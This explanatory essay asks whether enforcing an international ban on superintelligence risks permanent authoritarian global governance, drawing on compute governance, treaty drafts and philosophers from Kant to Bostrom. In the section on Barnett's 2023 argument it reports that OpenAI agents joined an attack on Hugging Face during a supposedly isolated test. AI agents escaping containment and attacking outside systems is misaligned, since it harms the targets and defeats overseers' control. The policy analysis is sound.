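# Enforcing an AI treaty without creating authoritarian global governance

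## What enforcing an AI treaty means and why it raises a fear of tyranny

An AI treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits or bans the development of the most dangerous AI systems. No such treaty is in force yet. Its advocates mainly want to stop superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think its makers could not control it and that it might kill everyone. To work, the treaty would need inspectors, a way to track computer hardware, and a way to stop any state or company that went ahead anyway. Critics fear that these powers could be used to create authoritarian global governance, in which people across all or most of the world live under a power they cannot remove, contest or escape. Their worst fear is lock-in, a political order so stable that nobody can undo it for generations, if ever.

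### What a treaty would forbid, and why it would start with chips

A ban on superintelligence is hard to write into law because nobody can say in advance which system will be superintelligent. Drafters therefore look for something an inspector can measure. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute, which is the computing power used to train or run AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the input a government can control. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Training a frontier model is also hard to hide, because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, and the amount of computing is easy to measure.

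Few companies also make the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants superintelligence prohibited, published a draft treaty in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of it, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. This bottleneck may not last. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was trying to build its own line of chips, though he thought it "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

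The usual measure of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer; the total over the whole run gives the model's scale. Some rough arithmetic shows why this number separates frontier laboratories from everyone else. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and in practice perhaps 40 percent of that. The full text of the MIRI draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size would keep one H100 busy for more than 300 years and a thousand of them for about four months. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need some twenty years. (Because chips differ, drafters convert them all into H100-equivalents,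 a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100.)

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the premise that if a treaty controls only compute, AI will keep improving through better data and algorithms. The MIRI draft therefore restricts some research as well as large training runs. This matters a good deal for the question of tyranny because research, unlike chips stored in warehouses, happens in people's heads, notebooks and conversations.

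### Verification and enforcement

Verification is how parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. Suppose two states have promised not to train new frontier models. An inspector from one visits a data centre in the other and checks whether its chips are answering users' questions with an existing model, which the treaty allows, or training a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers this kind of check and how to locate the chips, but deliberately leaves out punishment.

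Enforcement is what states do to prevent or punish a violation, from sanctions to force. In June 2025, for example, the United States struck Iran in an attack that aimed to disrupt the country's ability to make nuclear weapons. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a ban, cites the strike as a precedent. The strike shows that a government will use limited force against a dangerous technology, but the US government chose the target and timing, and no treaty body ordered the attack.

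Verification and enforcement carry different risks. Verification yields information, including commercial and military secrets and perhaps the private dealings of researchers. Enforcement gives somebody the power to hurt those who disobey. An inspectorate, an international body that checks compliance with a treaty, can verify without enforcing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, inspects nuclear sites but has no troops. Tyranny would need both powers, or at least close cooperation between the bodies that hold them.

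### The worry, step by step

The argument that a treaty leads towards tyranny usually runs like this:

1. A ban must hold everywhere, because one country that builds the forbidden system endangers all the others.
2. So somebody must be able to detect hidden work anywhere.
3. So somebody needs intrusive powers over every state.
4. Whoever holds those powers can turn them to other ends.
5. Because the powers reach everywhere, no outside power remains to correct the abuse.

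Few people dispute that an AI ban would have to be worldwide, even among those who would like to. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a deal between the US and China without enforcement elsewhere might last perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. Those are guesses from 2025, but the overall pattern is plausible. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, starts from much the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. He wrote on 30 November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not get there first, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

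People disagree about how much coercion a worldwide ban would take. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. If he is right, most states would police themselves and the enforcement apparatus could stay small. But this depends on leaders everywhere agreeing about the danger. The book's website makes a similar case but still concludes that monitoring and enforcement are necessary because some leaders will not agree.

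How hard it is to detect violations depends on what there is to hide. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that satellites can see the data centres that matter today, but that monitoring could become impossible as chips and algorithms improve. For now, enforcement would mean watching a modest number of very large buildings. Later, it could mean watching something much closer to every building. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined an extreme version, a world in which everyone wears a monitoring device.

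The sharpest disagreement is over intrusive powers. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a ban adopted now "would not need to be particularly invasive" and would affect ordinary people no more than controls on nuclear weapons technology do. It concedes that meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, and its argument depends on governments acting before then. The argument seems fairly strong for chips but is weaker for research, where verification means interviewing scientists and encouraging informants. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would keep the number under watch small but do little to reassure them.

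Hardly anybody denies that enforcement powers could be subject to mission creep, the use of a power or a set of data for purposes beyond the one it was created for. Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute, but they warn that careless governance threatens privacy and concentrates power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing. The disagreement is over how likely abuse is and whether safeguards would hold. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, joint control by several states, and transparency. Their main defence, however, is their view that an uncontrolled race carries the greater authoritarian risk.

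The remaining claim is that nobody would be left outside to put things right. Without this claim, the argument predicts only familiar abuses, which citizens, courts or rival states sometimes manage to end, rather than lock-in. It is also the step that follows least directly from the one before. Universal membership in a treaty is not universal rule. Nearly every state belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet its members keep their own armies, courts and disputes. A critic can reply that AI enforcement would have to go further, because a single successful violation might be fatal, and a regime that tolerates no exceptions has a reason to weaken anyone strong enough to resist it. Whether it would do so depends on who holds the powers, which the argument leaves open by referring only to "somebody".

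### Three different tyrannies

One possible holder of the power to enforce a treaty is a world government, a central authority above all states with its own means of coercion. This picture dominates American official rhetoric. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, and his science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as The Irish Times reported in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Fear of tyranny may not be the only motive. Trump also said that he would rather not cooperate closely with China because the United States was well ahead. The MIRI draft, however, creates no global police force and leaves sanctions and military action to the states that sign.

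A cartel of great powers could arise with much less institution-building. Two or three governments would write the rules, judge violations and bind everyone else, while keeping exemptions or a veto for themselves. Smaller countries already worry about something like it. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Days earlier, 22 political leaders had called for controls on frontier AI and asked the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance, but neither the United States nor China signed. An opinion piece from India, The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), complains that the two have "built a private room for themselves". A dialogue binds nobody, so this is more evidence that people fear a cartel than that one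 exists. But the MIRI draft would start with an executive council of the United States and China, because no ban could work without them.

Repression at home is the danger that requires the least new power. A government could cite its treaty duties to put researchers under surveillance, seize computers, or decide which universities may study what, and then use the same files and officers against journalists or opponents. Scher and colleagues admit that centralised AI infrastructure, monitored training runs and tracked researchers are open to such misuse. A government that does this may still be complying fully with the treaty. Foreign inspectors would find no illegal training run, and other governments, pleased with the result, would have little reason to complain about the methods.

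People who treat these dangers as one tend to propose the wrong remedy. Leaving the policing to national governments is a good way to avoid a world state, but it gives new tools to the governments most likely to misuse them at home. A strong international inspectorate might restrain such governments and dilute the influence of the great powers, but it would put more authority at the centre. Giving every country an equal vote would weaken a cartel, but the United States and China might then stay out, and the ban would fail at the start.

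### What evidence there is

As of early December 2026, no AI treaty in this sense is in force. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling on member states to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted it within a year and under independent oversight. The Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has the support of 88 states, including the United States and China, but TechRider's *A fost semnat cel mai amplu acord privind inteligența artificială* (2026) reports that twelve of them agreed to support it only after the text described its principles as voluntary and non-binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, has a binding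 AI convention open for signature. It needs five ratifications to enter into force and in September 2026 had one, from the European Union, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so even in force it would not ban the development of anything.

Nobody can study how an enforced AI treaty turned out, so the debate relies on indirect evidence. Philosophers can show that a path from enforcement to permanent tyranny is coherent, but this gives little indication of how likely it is. Numerical estimates of the competing risks make their assumptions explicit but still depend on them. Draft treaties show which powers advocates want, but not how officials would use those powers twenty years later. Engineers can test whether an inspector could confirm what a chip is doing without reading the owner's data,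 though a government might still prefer a more intrusive tool. Work on designing oversight bodies (courts, commissioners or committees that check those who hold surveillance or enforcement powers) has been mostly theoretical.

The records of real inspectorates and surveillance agencies are the best evidence of how people behave once they hold such powers, but they come from a different setting. IAEA inspectors look for nuclear material, which is in some ways easier to define than forbidden research, and they work among states that remain free to resist them. Surveillance agencies in democracies answer, however imperfectly, to courts, legislatures and a press, and other countries are outside their reach. Every recorded abuse, and every correction of one, therefore happened in a world where no single authority controlled every country. The absence of any global tyranny so far is not very reassuring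 either, because for most of history no ruler could watch the whole planet.

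## Philosophical arguments that global enforcement could become permanent tyranny

The fear of a worldwide state is much older than AI. Most of the arguments below concern world government in general, and the writers disagree about the source of the danger. Some argue that a universal state would become despotic, others that frightened people would build one anyway, and others that nobody could then get rid of it. These arguments count against an AI treaty only if all three claims are true and enforcing a single ban requires a world government.

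### Why a universal state might turn despotic

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant asks how states could end war permanently. States have no common law above them, so each judges its own case and settles disputes by fighting. Individuals in that position would escape it by submitting to a government that could compel them all. Kant accepts that, by the same logic, states should in principle form a world republic. But he settles for a league of free states that keeps the peace and protects each member's independence, without the power to compel anyone.

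One reason is that states do not want a world republic. They "reject in practice what is correct in theory". They also differ from individuals in already having laws and a constitution at home, and Kant thinks this frees them from any duty to submit to a wider constitution that outsiders press on them. The fear of tyranny comes in a supplement to the same essay, whose title some translators render as *Toward Perpetual Peace*. It runs roughly as follows:

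1. Every ruler would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the whole world.
2. If one of them succeeded, the separate states would merge into a universal monarchy.
3. Laws lose their force as the territory of a government grows.
4. So the universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism, and in the end it would collapse into anarchy.

Kant concludes that many independent states are better than one that has swallowed the rest, even though independence leaves them at risk of war.

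The last step of Kant's argument makes it hard to use against an AI treaty, because the despotism he predicts, though bad, collapses instead of becoming permanent. His reason for expecting the collapse also dates from a century when orders travelled by horse and ship. A modern government can reach a distant province in seconds, so size alone need not weaken its laws. Despotism is therefore less inevitable than Kant thought, but a ruler who was despotic for some other reason could hold on for longer.

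The universal monarchy Kant criticizes also differs from a treaty in that it grows by force or trickery, whereas states would join a treaty by consent. In that respect an AI treaty looks more like Kant's league. But the league could not stop a member from training a forbidden model, and Kant admits that it would always be in danger of breaking down. An advocate of enforcement can fairly reply that occasional failure is tolerable when it leads to an ordinary war, but much less so when it might lead to extinction.

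Two of Kant's smaller remarks apply more directly to a treaty body. He wants to forbid spying in war because it would continue into peacetime, an early version of the worry about mission creep. He also defines despotism by how a government works rather than by how many people rule. A government is despotic if it carries out laws it made itself, and republican if it separates those powers. By this test, a council that wrote the rules on AI, judged violations and ordered the punishment would be despotic even if every country had a seat on it.

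### Why people might build one anyway

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known modern argument for much stronger global powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck.

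As an example of a black ball, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, because other scientists would have rediscovered it, and they could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to destroy a city, but among billions of people that would be enough to destroy many cities.

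Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point produce a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests clash. People's motives also vary widely, so many will act for gain and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

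Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which such a world could be vulnerable:

| Type | Who causes the damage | His example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any of a large number of individuals or small groups | Easy nuclear weapons | Near-perfect policing inside every state, plus global governance if some states refuse |
| 2a | A few powerful actors with a strong incentive to act | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
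| 2b | A great many actors, each doing slight harm | Much worse global warming | Global governance, with intense surveillance only where the behaviour is hard to see |
| 0 | Actors who take a hidden risk in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution and better risk assessment, which help only a little |

The argument for stronger powers then has the following form:

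1. Some future technology may make devastation extremely likely under the present world order.
2. Slowing down dangerous research and improving people's motives would not protect against every such technology.
3. Very effective policing within states, together with effective governance between them, would protect against most.
4. So there is a reason to want both, and its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

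Bostrom uses a short piece of fiction to illustrate how far policing might have to go. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can ask for a better view or dispatch police or a drone. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world economic output. He says in a note that the Orwellian name is intentional.

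Bostrom says that he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance, though some critics have read his discussion as a plan. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks the remedies as a one-size-fits-all antidote. A commenter there objected that Bostrom also discusses their downsides. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", since the rulers might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. Even a system its builders intended to leave switched off would create a risk of what he calls "turnkey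 totalitarianism".

Still, Bostrom makes a case for the remedy, though he declines to say whether the case is strong enough. He argues that waiting for a clear danger could be fatal, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. He also suggests that a careful project in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preempting a cruder one that a government starts in a panic. He thinks some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

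In his notes, Bostrom points out a problem with the third premise. He considers rulers who would kill a large share of their own people to stay in power, when AI police could suppress any revolt and robots could replace workers. He counts this as a special case of a Type-2a vulnerability. In that world, stronger policing would protect people from dangerous individuals but leave them more exposed to their own government. He accepts that either remedy could in theory leave civilisation more vulnerable overall.

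The more important limit of Bostrom's argument, for an AI treaty, is that he wants *general* protection, against inventions nobody has thought of yet. Making everyone wear a "freedom tag", his proposed surveillance device, makes some sense if the next catastrophic technology could be built in any kitchen or garage. An AI treaty covers one technology, which governments can already name and which, for now, is known to need large numbers of special chips. Bostrom himself says it may be prudent to begin with particular fields, for example by tracking key materials and equipment in biotechnology, though he warns that such measures cover only some dangers and might not last. This is a reason to doubt that an AI treaty would make the world safe in general, but the treaty's narrow scope also means that it does not need to put everyone under constant surveillance.

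### The political use of fear

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, sees the same link between catastrophe and world government and draws a warning from it. He set out the argument in an interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times in June 2025, in lectures in San Francisco later that year, and in an essay with Sam Wolfe. Thiel puts it in Christian terms, as a prediction about how the Antichrist would come to power, but it does not depend on theology:

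1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI give people real reasons to fear the end of the world.
2. The usual political answer to each of these dangers is an authority over the whole world.
3. Nobody could resist or escape such an authority.
4. So the best strategy for a would-be tyrant is to talk constantly about catastrophe and promise safety.

Thiel does not deny the dangers, but he thinks people worry a great deal about destruction and far too little about what they would accept to avoid it. This explains why free people would hand over so much power, which other arguments about tyranny often leave unclear. Bostrom's own scenario supports him. Bostrom thinks that after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support universal surveillance, and might also support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

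The second premise is the weakest. If fear of catastrophe reliably led to world government, the Cold War should have produced one, because both superpowers accepted for decades that they could be annihilated. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb favoured the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear energy under international control, but it was never adopted. Later efforts produced only limited disarmament. Fear seems to have made the great powers guard their independence more closely. It did expand secret powers within states, so it may predict domestic repression better than it predicts a world state.

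Thiel also overstates what controlling AI would involve. He told Douthat that it would take a world government that logged every keystroke on every computer. Existing proposals are mostly about large data centres, and Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing altogether. Thiel could answer that controls would expand beyond these limits. That is a serious objection, but it is a claim about how institutions change, and it needs evidence from real institutions.

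A more basic difficulty is that the argument works equally well against true and false warnings. A tyrant could exploit fear of a real asteroid as well as an imaginary one. People cannot judge how large a danger is, or what to do about it, from the fact that somebody might exploit it. At most, that possibility gives them a reason to ask for evidence before they hand over powers, and to be suspicious of any emergency with no end date.

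Thiel has a financial interest in the outcome. He has invested in AI, and Palantir sells software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. Douthat suggested to him that the tyrant in his story might well use the tools he was helping to build, and Thiel replied that he did not think that was what he was doing. His financial interest is a good reason to check his factual claims, and it makes him an odd spokesman against surveillance, but it does not refute his argument. Bostrom holds a version of the third premise, in a paper that leans toward the opposite conclusion.

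### Why such a state might never end

No tyranny has yet proved permanent. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan asks what could make one permanent. Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of their subjects' lives. Describing the draft on Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that the best thing one could say about the main totalitarian governments was that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

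Caplan's argument builds on this pattern:

1. Rival states and changes of leader are the main things that have brought totalitarian rule to an end.
2. A world state would have no rivals.
3. New technology might remove the problem of succession.
4. So a totalitarian world state could last for an extremely long time.

Rival states can defeat a regime in war, as the Allies defeated Nazi Germany. They can take in people who flee, and their existence shows those who stay that life could be different. Leaders also notice when rivals do better, since a country that falls far behind its neighbours is in danger. A world state could be poor and stagnant, and no one would have a better country to compare it with.

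Succession matters because a new leader may not share the old one's beliefs, or may be too tired of terror to continue it. Stalin could kill his opponents, but he could not control what his successors did after his death. Medical technology that greatly extended a ruler's life would delay succession. Better ways of judging loyalty could also help a ruling party keep future reformers out of top positions.

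Caplan gave a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more, an estimate he repeated on Econlib (2008). He called the question complex and his answer guesswork. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, 5 percent comes to about half a percent per century. The estimate covers every route to such a government, including conquest, so it does not isolate the risk from a treaty. But Caplan warns that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks "could easily be paving the way" for totalitarianism, which he regards as the greater threat.

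The historical evidence for the first premise is thin, because there have been only a handful of totalitarian regimes and one of them, North Korea, does not fit it very well. Its ruling family has handed over power twice, in 1994 and 2011, with a much richer and freer rival across the border, so neither check works every time. This makes Caplan's conclusion look a little worse, since a regime can apparently survive for generations even with the checks in place. But it also means that very durable tyranny can arise without abolishing rival states, so a treaty's opponents cannot assume that keeping the world divided solves the problem.

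Caplan's argument is also mostly about how long a totalitarian world state would last, and less about how an ordinary world government, let alone a treaty body, would become totalitarian. World government is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of control he fears, though it would make that control much harder to undo. He also thinks that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, yet in some ways better equipped to deal with the ones they take seriously. A dictator who believed superintelligence was dangerous could presumably stop it quickly, but one who didn't could stop anyone from raising the alarm.

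### Mutual restraint as a third option

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Deudney rejects the choice between independent states, which may destroy each other, and a single state, which may enslave everyone. He draws on an old republican tradition, which holds that people's security depends on restraints on violent power. Those restraints are missing both under anarchy, where nothing stops states from attacking each other, and under hierarchy, where one unchecked ruler stands above everybody. Deudney therefore thinks that restraining violent power is the remedy for both dangers.

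Deudney's article *The Philadelphian system* (1995) calls that remedy "negarchy", an arrangement in which the parties bind one another through shared institutions and no party or central body is strong enough to rule the rest. His example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. Its members were more closely bound than allies but kept considerable power, and the arrangement was meant to guard against both war between the states and despotism at home. Kant thought something similar could work within a single state, where even a nation of devils could live under good laws if the constitution set their selfish aims against each other.

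Deudney argues that technology has enlarged the area within which people need mutual restraint, and that in the nuclear age this area is the whole world. According to the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, he holds that security now depends on a "mutually restraining world government", and that people will lose their political freedom unless they form new global unions. Kant's universal monarchy and Deudney's union would both be called world governments in everyday speech, but only in Deudney's could anyone refuse the centre's demands.

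The American example is not very comforting, however. Slavery lasted throughout the period, and the independence that protected the states from a central despot also protected slaveholders from outside interference. An AI treaty that carefully limited its central body could likewise protect a government that used treaty duties to persecute its own citizens. The Union also broke down in a civil war, even though its members had far more in common than the United States and China do.

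Letting each party block the others may also prevent a response to a real emergency. Someone who thinks a forbidden training run could cause extinction within weeks will find it hard to accept a system designed to make joint action difficult. Deudney's theory shows that a government can be restrained, but not that a restrained government would act quickly enough to enforce a ban on superintelligence.

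### Does enforcing one rule take a world government?

To use any of these arguments against an AI treaty, a critic has to show that enforcing one rule everywhere requires someone to govern everywhere. A general world government would have the authority to make law on any subject, enough force to overcome any state, and direct power over individuals. An AI ban needs some of these much more than others.

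Enforcing an AI treaty does not require general lawmaking authority. Even Bostrom, who wants protection from a much wider range of dangers, limits his argument to problems that would devastate civilisation if left unsolved. He says it gives no reason to make states cooperate on many other issues. He also cites the Montreal Protocol, under which states agreed to phase out the industrial chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They did not have to merge their governments to do it.

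The ozone comparison is limited, though, because ozone-depleting chemicals do their damage gradually, so a treaty can work even if a few factories cheat for a few years. Bostrom makes the same point about carbon emissions, where it is tolerable if some polluters evade the rules. An AI treaty may not have that margin for error. If one successful violation could be fatal, enforcers have to stop nearly every attempt before it succeeds, and they will want stronger powers than ozone inspectors had. How intrusive a rule becomes probably depends more on how many violations are tolerable than on how many countries it covers.

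The power to use force is harder to confine to one subject than the power to make law. A treaty can limit its enforcers to AI on paper, but an army strong enough to defeat any state over a data centre could also do so over something else. A concern with catastrophe rules out little by itself. Under Bostrom's hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant and able to impose a solution on everyone in an emergency. Most people would call that a large step towards tyranny, even if the superpower sincerely believed there was an emergency.

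But the force does not have to belong to a single body. If inspectors can only report, and separate states with their own armies decide whether to act, the power to overcome a violator exists only while those states agree. A coalition that formed to shut down an illegal data centre would have to form again, with new arguments, before it could change a government or seize a mine. This arrangement is much closer to Deudney's union than to Kant's universal monarchy, and Caplan's rival states would still exist. However, two or three great powers could still form a cartel, since they could agree on other things as well.

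Whether enforcement requires direct power over individuals depends on the state of the technology. Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a Type-2a problem, in which a leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. For problems of this type, he is unsure that watching ordinary citizens would help and thinks it might make matters worse, since stronger states have often fought bloodier wars. In such a race, a ban would need inspectors in data centres and agreements between governments, and most people would never notice it.

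If a small group could one day build a dangerous system on ordinary computers, AI would become a Type-1 problem, and Bostrom's analysis would point towards both policing and global governance. He argues that if a country refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their freedom or had a constitutional right to privacy, other states would have grounds for complaint and would regard it much as they regard a failed state that shelters pirates. A single rule would then limit what every country's constitution could protect. Restrictions on research, such as those in the MIRI draft, already do this to some extent.

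## Why policing AI could become more intrusive over time

An AI treaty can set its limits in chips or FLOP, but its purpose is to keep people from reaching a certain capability, and the compute needed for any given capability has been falling fast for more than a decade. A limit that is strict enough this year may be too loose in a few years. Enforcers would then have to lower it to cover smaller machines and more owners. Whether a ban would ever have to reach ordinary computers depends on how quickly developers learn to do the same work with fewer chips.

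### The argument in 2023

The fullest early statement is Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), which he wrote that September for an online debate about pausing AI. By an indefinite pause he meant legal restrictions that hold advanced AI back by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He put the chance that society would impose one at between 10 and 50 percent. His argument goes roughly like this:

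1. AI could make a country enormously rich, so every country has a strong reason to break a ban.
2. Countries have failed to get rid of tax havens, where the reward for breaking ranks is much smaller. A lasting ban would therefore need very strong global coordination, and probably a world government.
3. Better hardware and better algorithms keep making AI cheaper to train, so more and more people could break the ban.
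4. Algorithms are ideas, so stopping their improvement means policing ideas.
5. A ban that lasted more than a few decades would therefore plausibly require a global police state.

For the third step, Barnett used an estimate of the human brain's computation to suggest that training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware ten times as expensive, a decade of progress could cancel the increase. He also cited a study of image recognition in which better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every nine months. Much of this progress came from small experiments and published insights. To stop it, he thought, governments would have to suppress "what is ordinarily considered free speech", which could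 lead to something like Bostrom's "freedom tag", a surveillance device that everyone would have to wear.

He called this conclusion uncertain because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate, and he did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. He said he would prefer a police state to an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was weak. He based that judgement on the good behaviour of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and later evidence has weakened it. In August 2026, the testing organisation METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face the previous month, during what should have been an isolated test. Such evidence could justify accepting more intrusion to enforce a ban, but it doesn't change how much intrusion enforcement would require.

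The comparison with tax havens best fits governments that think AI is safe. A tax haven gains money at other countries' expense. As Browne argues, no state gains from a technology that nobody can control, but a single government that thought the danger was exaggerated might be enough to break a ban. The comparison also leaves out how other countries would respond. Some advocates of an AI ban are openly prepared to use force against a data centre, though no country has bombed another for being a tax haven.

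In the same debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose doubted that governments could establish a global pause, but thought that if they did, the global government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She referred readers to Barnett for the reasoning, so this is not a separate argument from his. She also warned that a pause would become harder to enforce each year as hardware improved. The performance of graphics chips per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would rise 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one.

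The economist Robin Hanson has raised similar objections, most recently in 2026. He argues that the number of countries, companies and other organisations able to make, buy or rent powerful AI is rising fast. By contrast, the ingredients for nuclear weapons have stayed scarce for eighty years. Hanson also thinks that attempts to hold back big changes have typically blocked them indefinitely, and he sees little sign that researchers are close to dramatic gains in controlling AI, which would leave nothing to wait for during a pause. Some of his other premises are much less widely shared. He thinks AIs are unlikely to kill everyone soon, and he would value a successful AI civilisation highly even if it contained no humans. But readers can reject these views and still accept his point about how many organisations there would be to police.

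The technical premises of 2023 have partly held up. Nobody has shown that 10^24 FLOP is enough for human-level AI, and DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much, was not human-level at everything. But the claim was about what would eventually be possible, so this does not refute it. Belrose could fairly say in 2023 that most proposals for a pause left hardware research alone, but the MIRI draft would require new AI chips to be tracked from the factory. The biggest change is that researchers have since measured algorithmic progress in language models, and most of their estimates are faster than the one Barnett used.

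### How quickly a limit goes out of date

The MIRI draft would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* every year. Work that takes *N* chips today will take *N*/*r*^*t* chips after *t* years, if the training run lasts equally long. It fits on a single chip once *r*^*t* = *N*, which happens after

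*t* = ln *N* / ln *r* years.

For 16 chips and a threefold yearly fall, this gives ln 16 / ln 3, or about 2.5 years.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and several co-authors examined 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Scher and colleagues round this to 3 times a year and conclude that the largest group of chips a treaty could leave unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate.

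Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Its main method gives about 6 times a year, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI survey by someone who worked on some of the estimates. His best guess is 10 times a year.

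The highest figures come from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper took several levels of capability and measured how fast the minimum training compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

Sixteen chips are far too few to train a frontier model today, so it also matters how long it would be before a frontier-sized run needs fewer chips than the treaty's limit. In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett, who did not write the 2023 essay, says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. The last column of the table uses the lower number.

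| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis of the rate | Work of 16 chips fits on 1 after | Work of 10,000 chips fits on 16 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.5 years | 5.9 years |
| 6 times | Many benchmarks on one scale | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 times | Best guess from a survey of estimates | 1.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 16 times | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025, median | 1 year | 2.3 years |
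| 60 times | Catch-up progress, weighted average | 8 months | 1.6 years |

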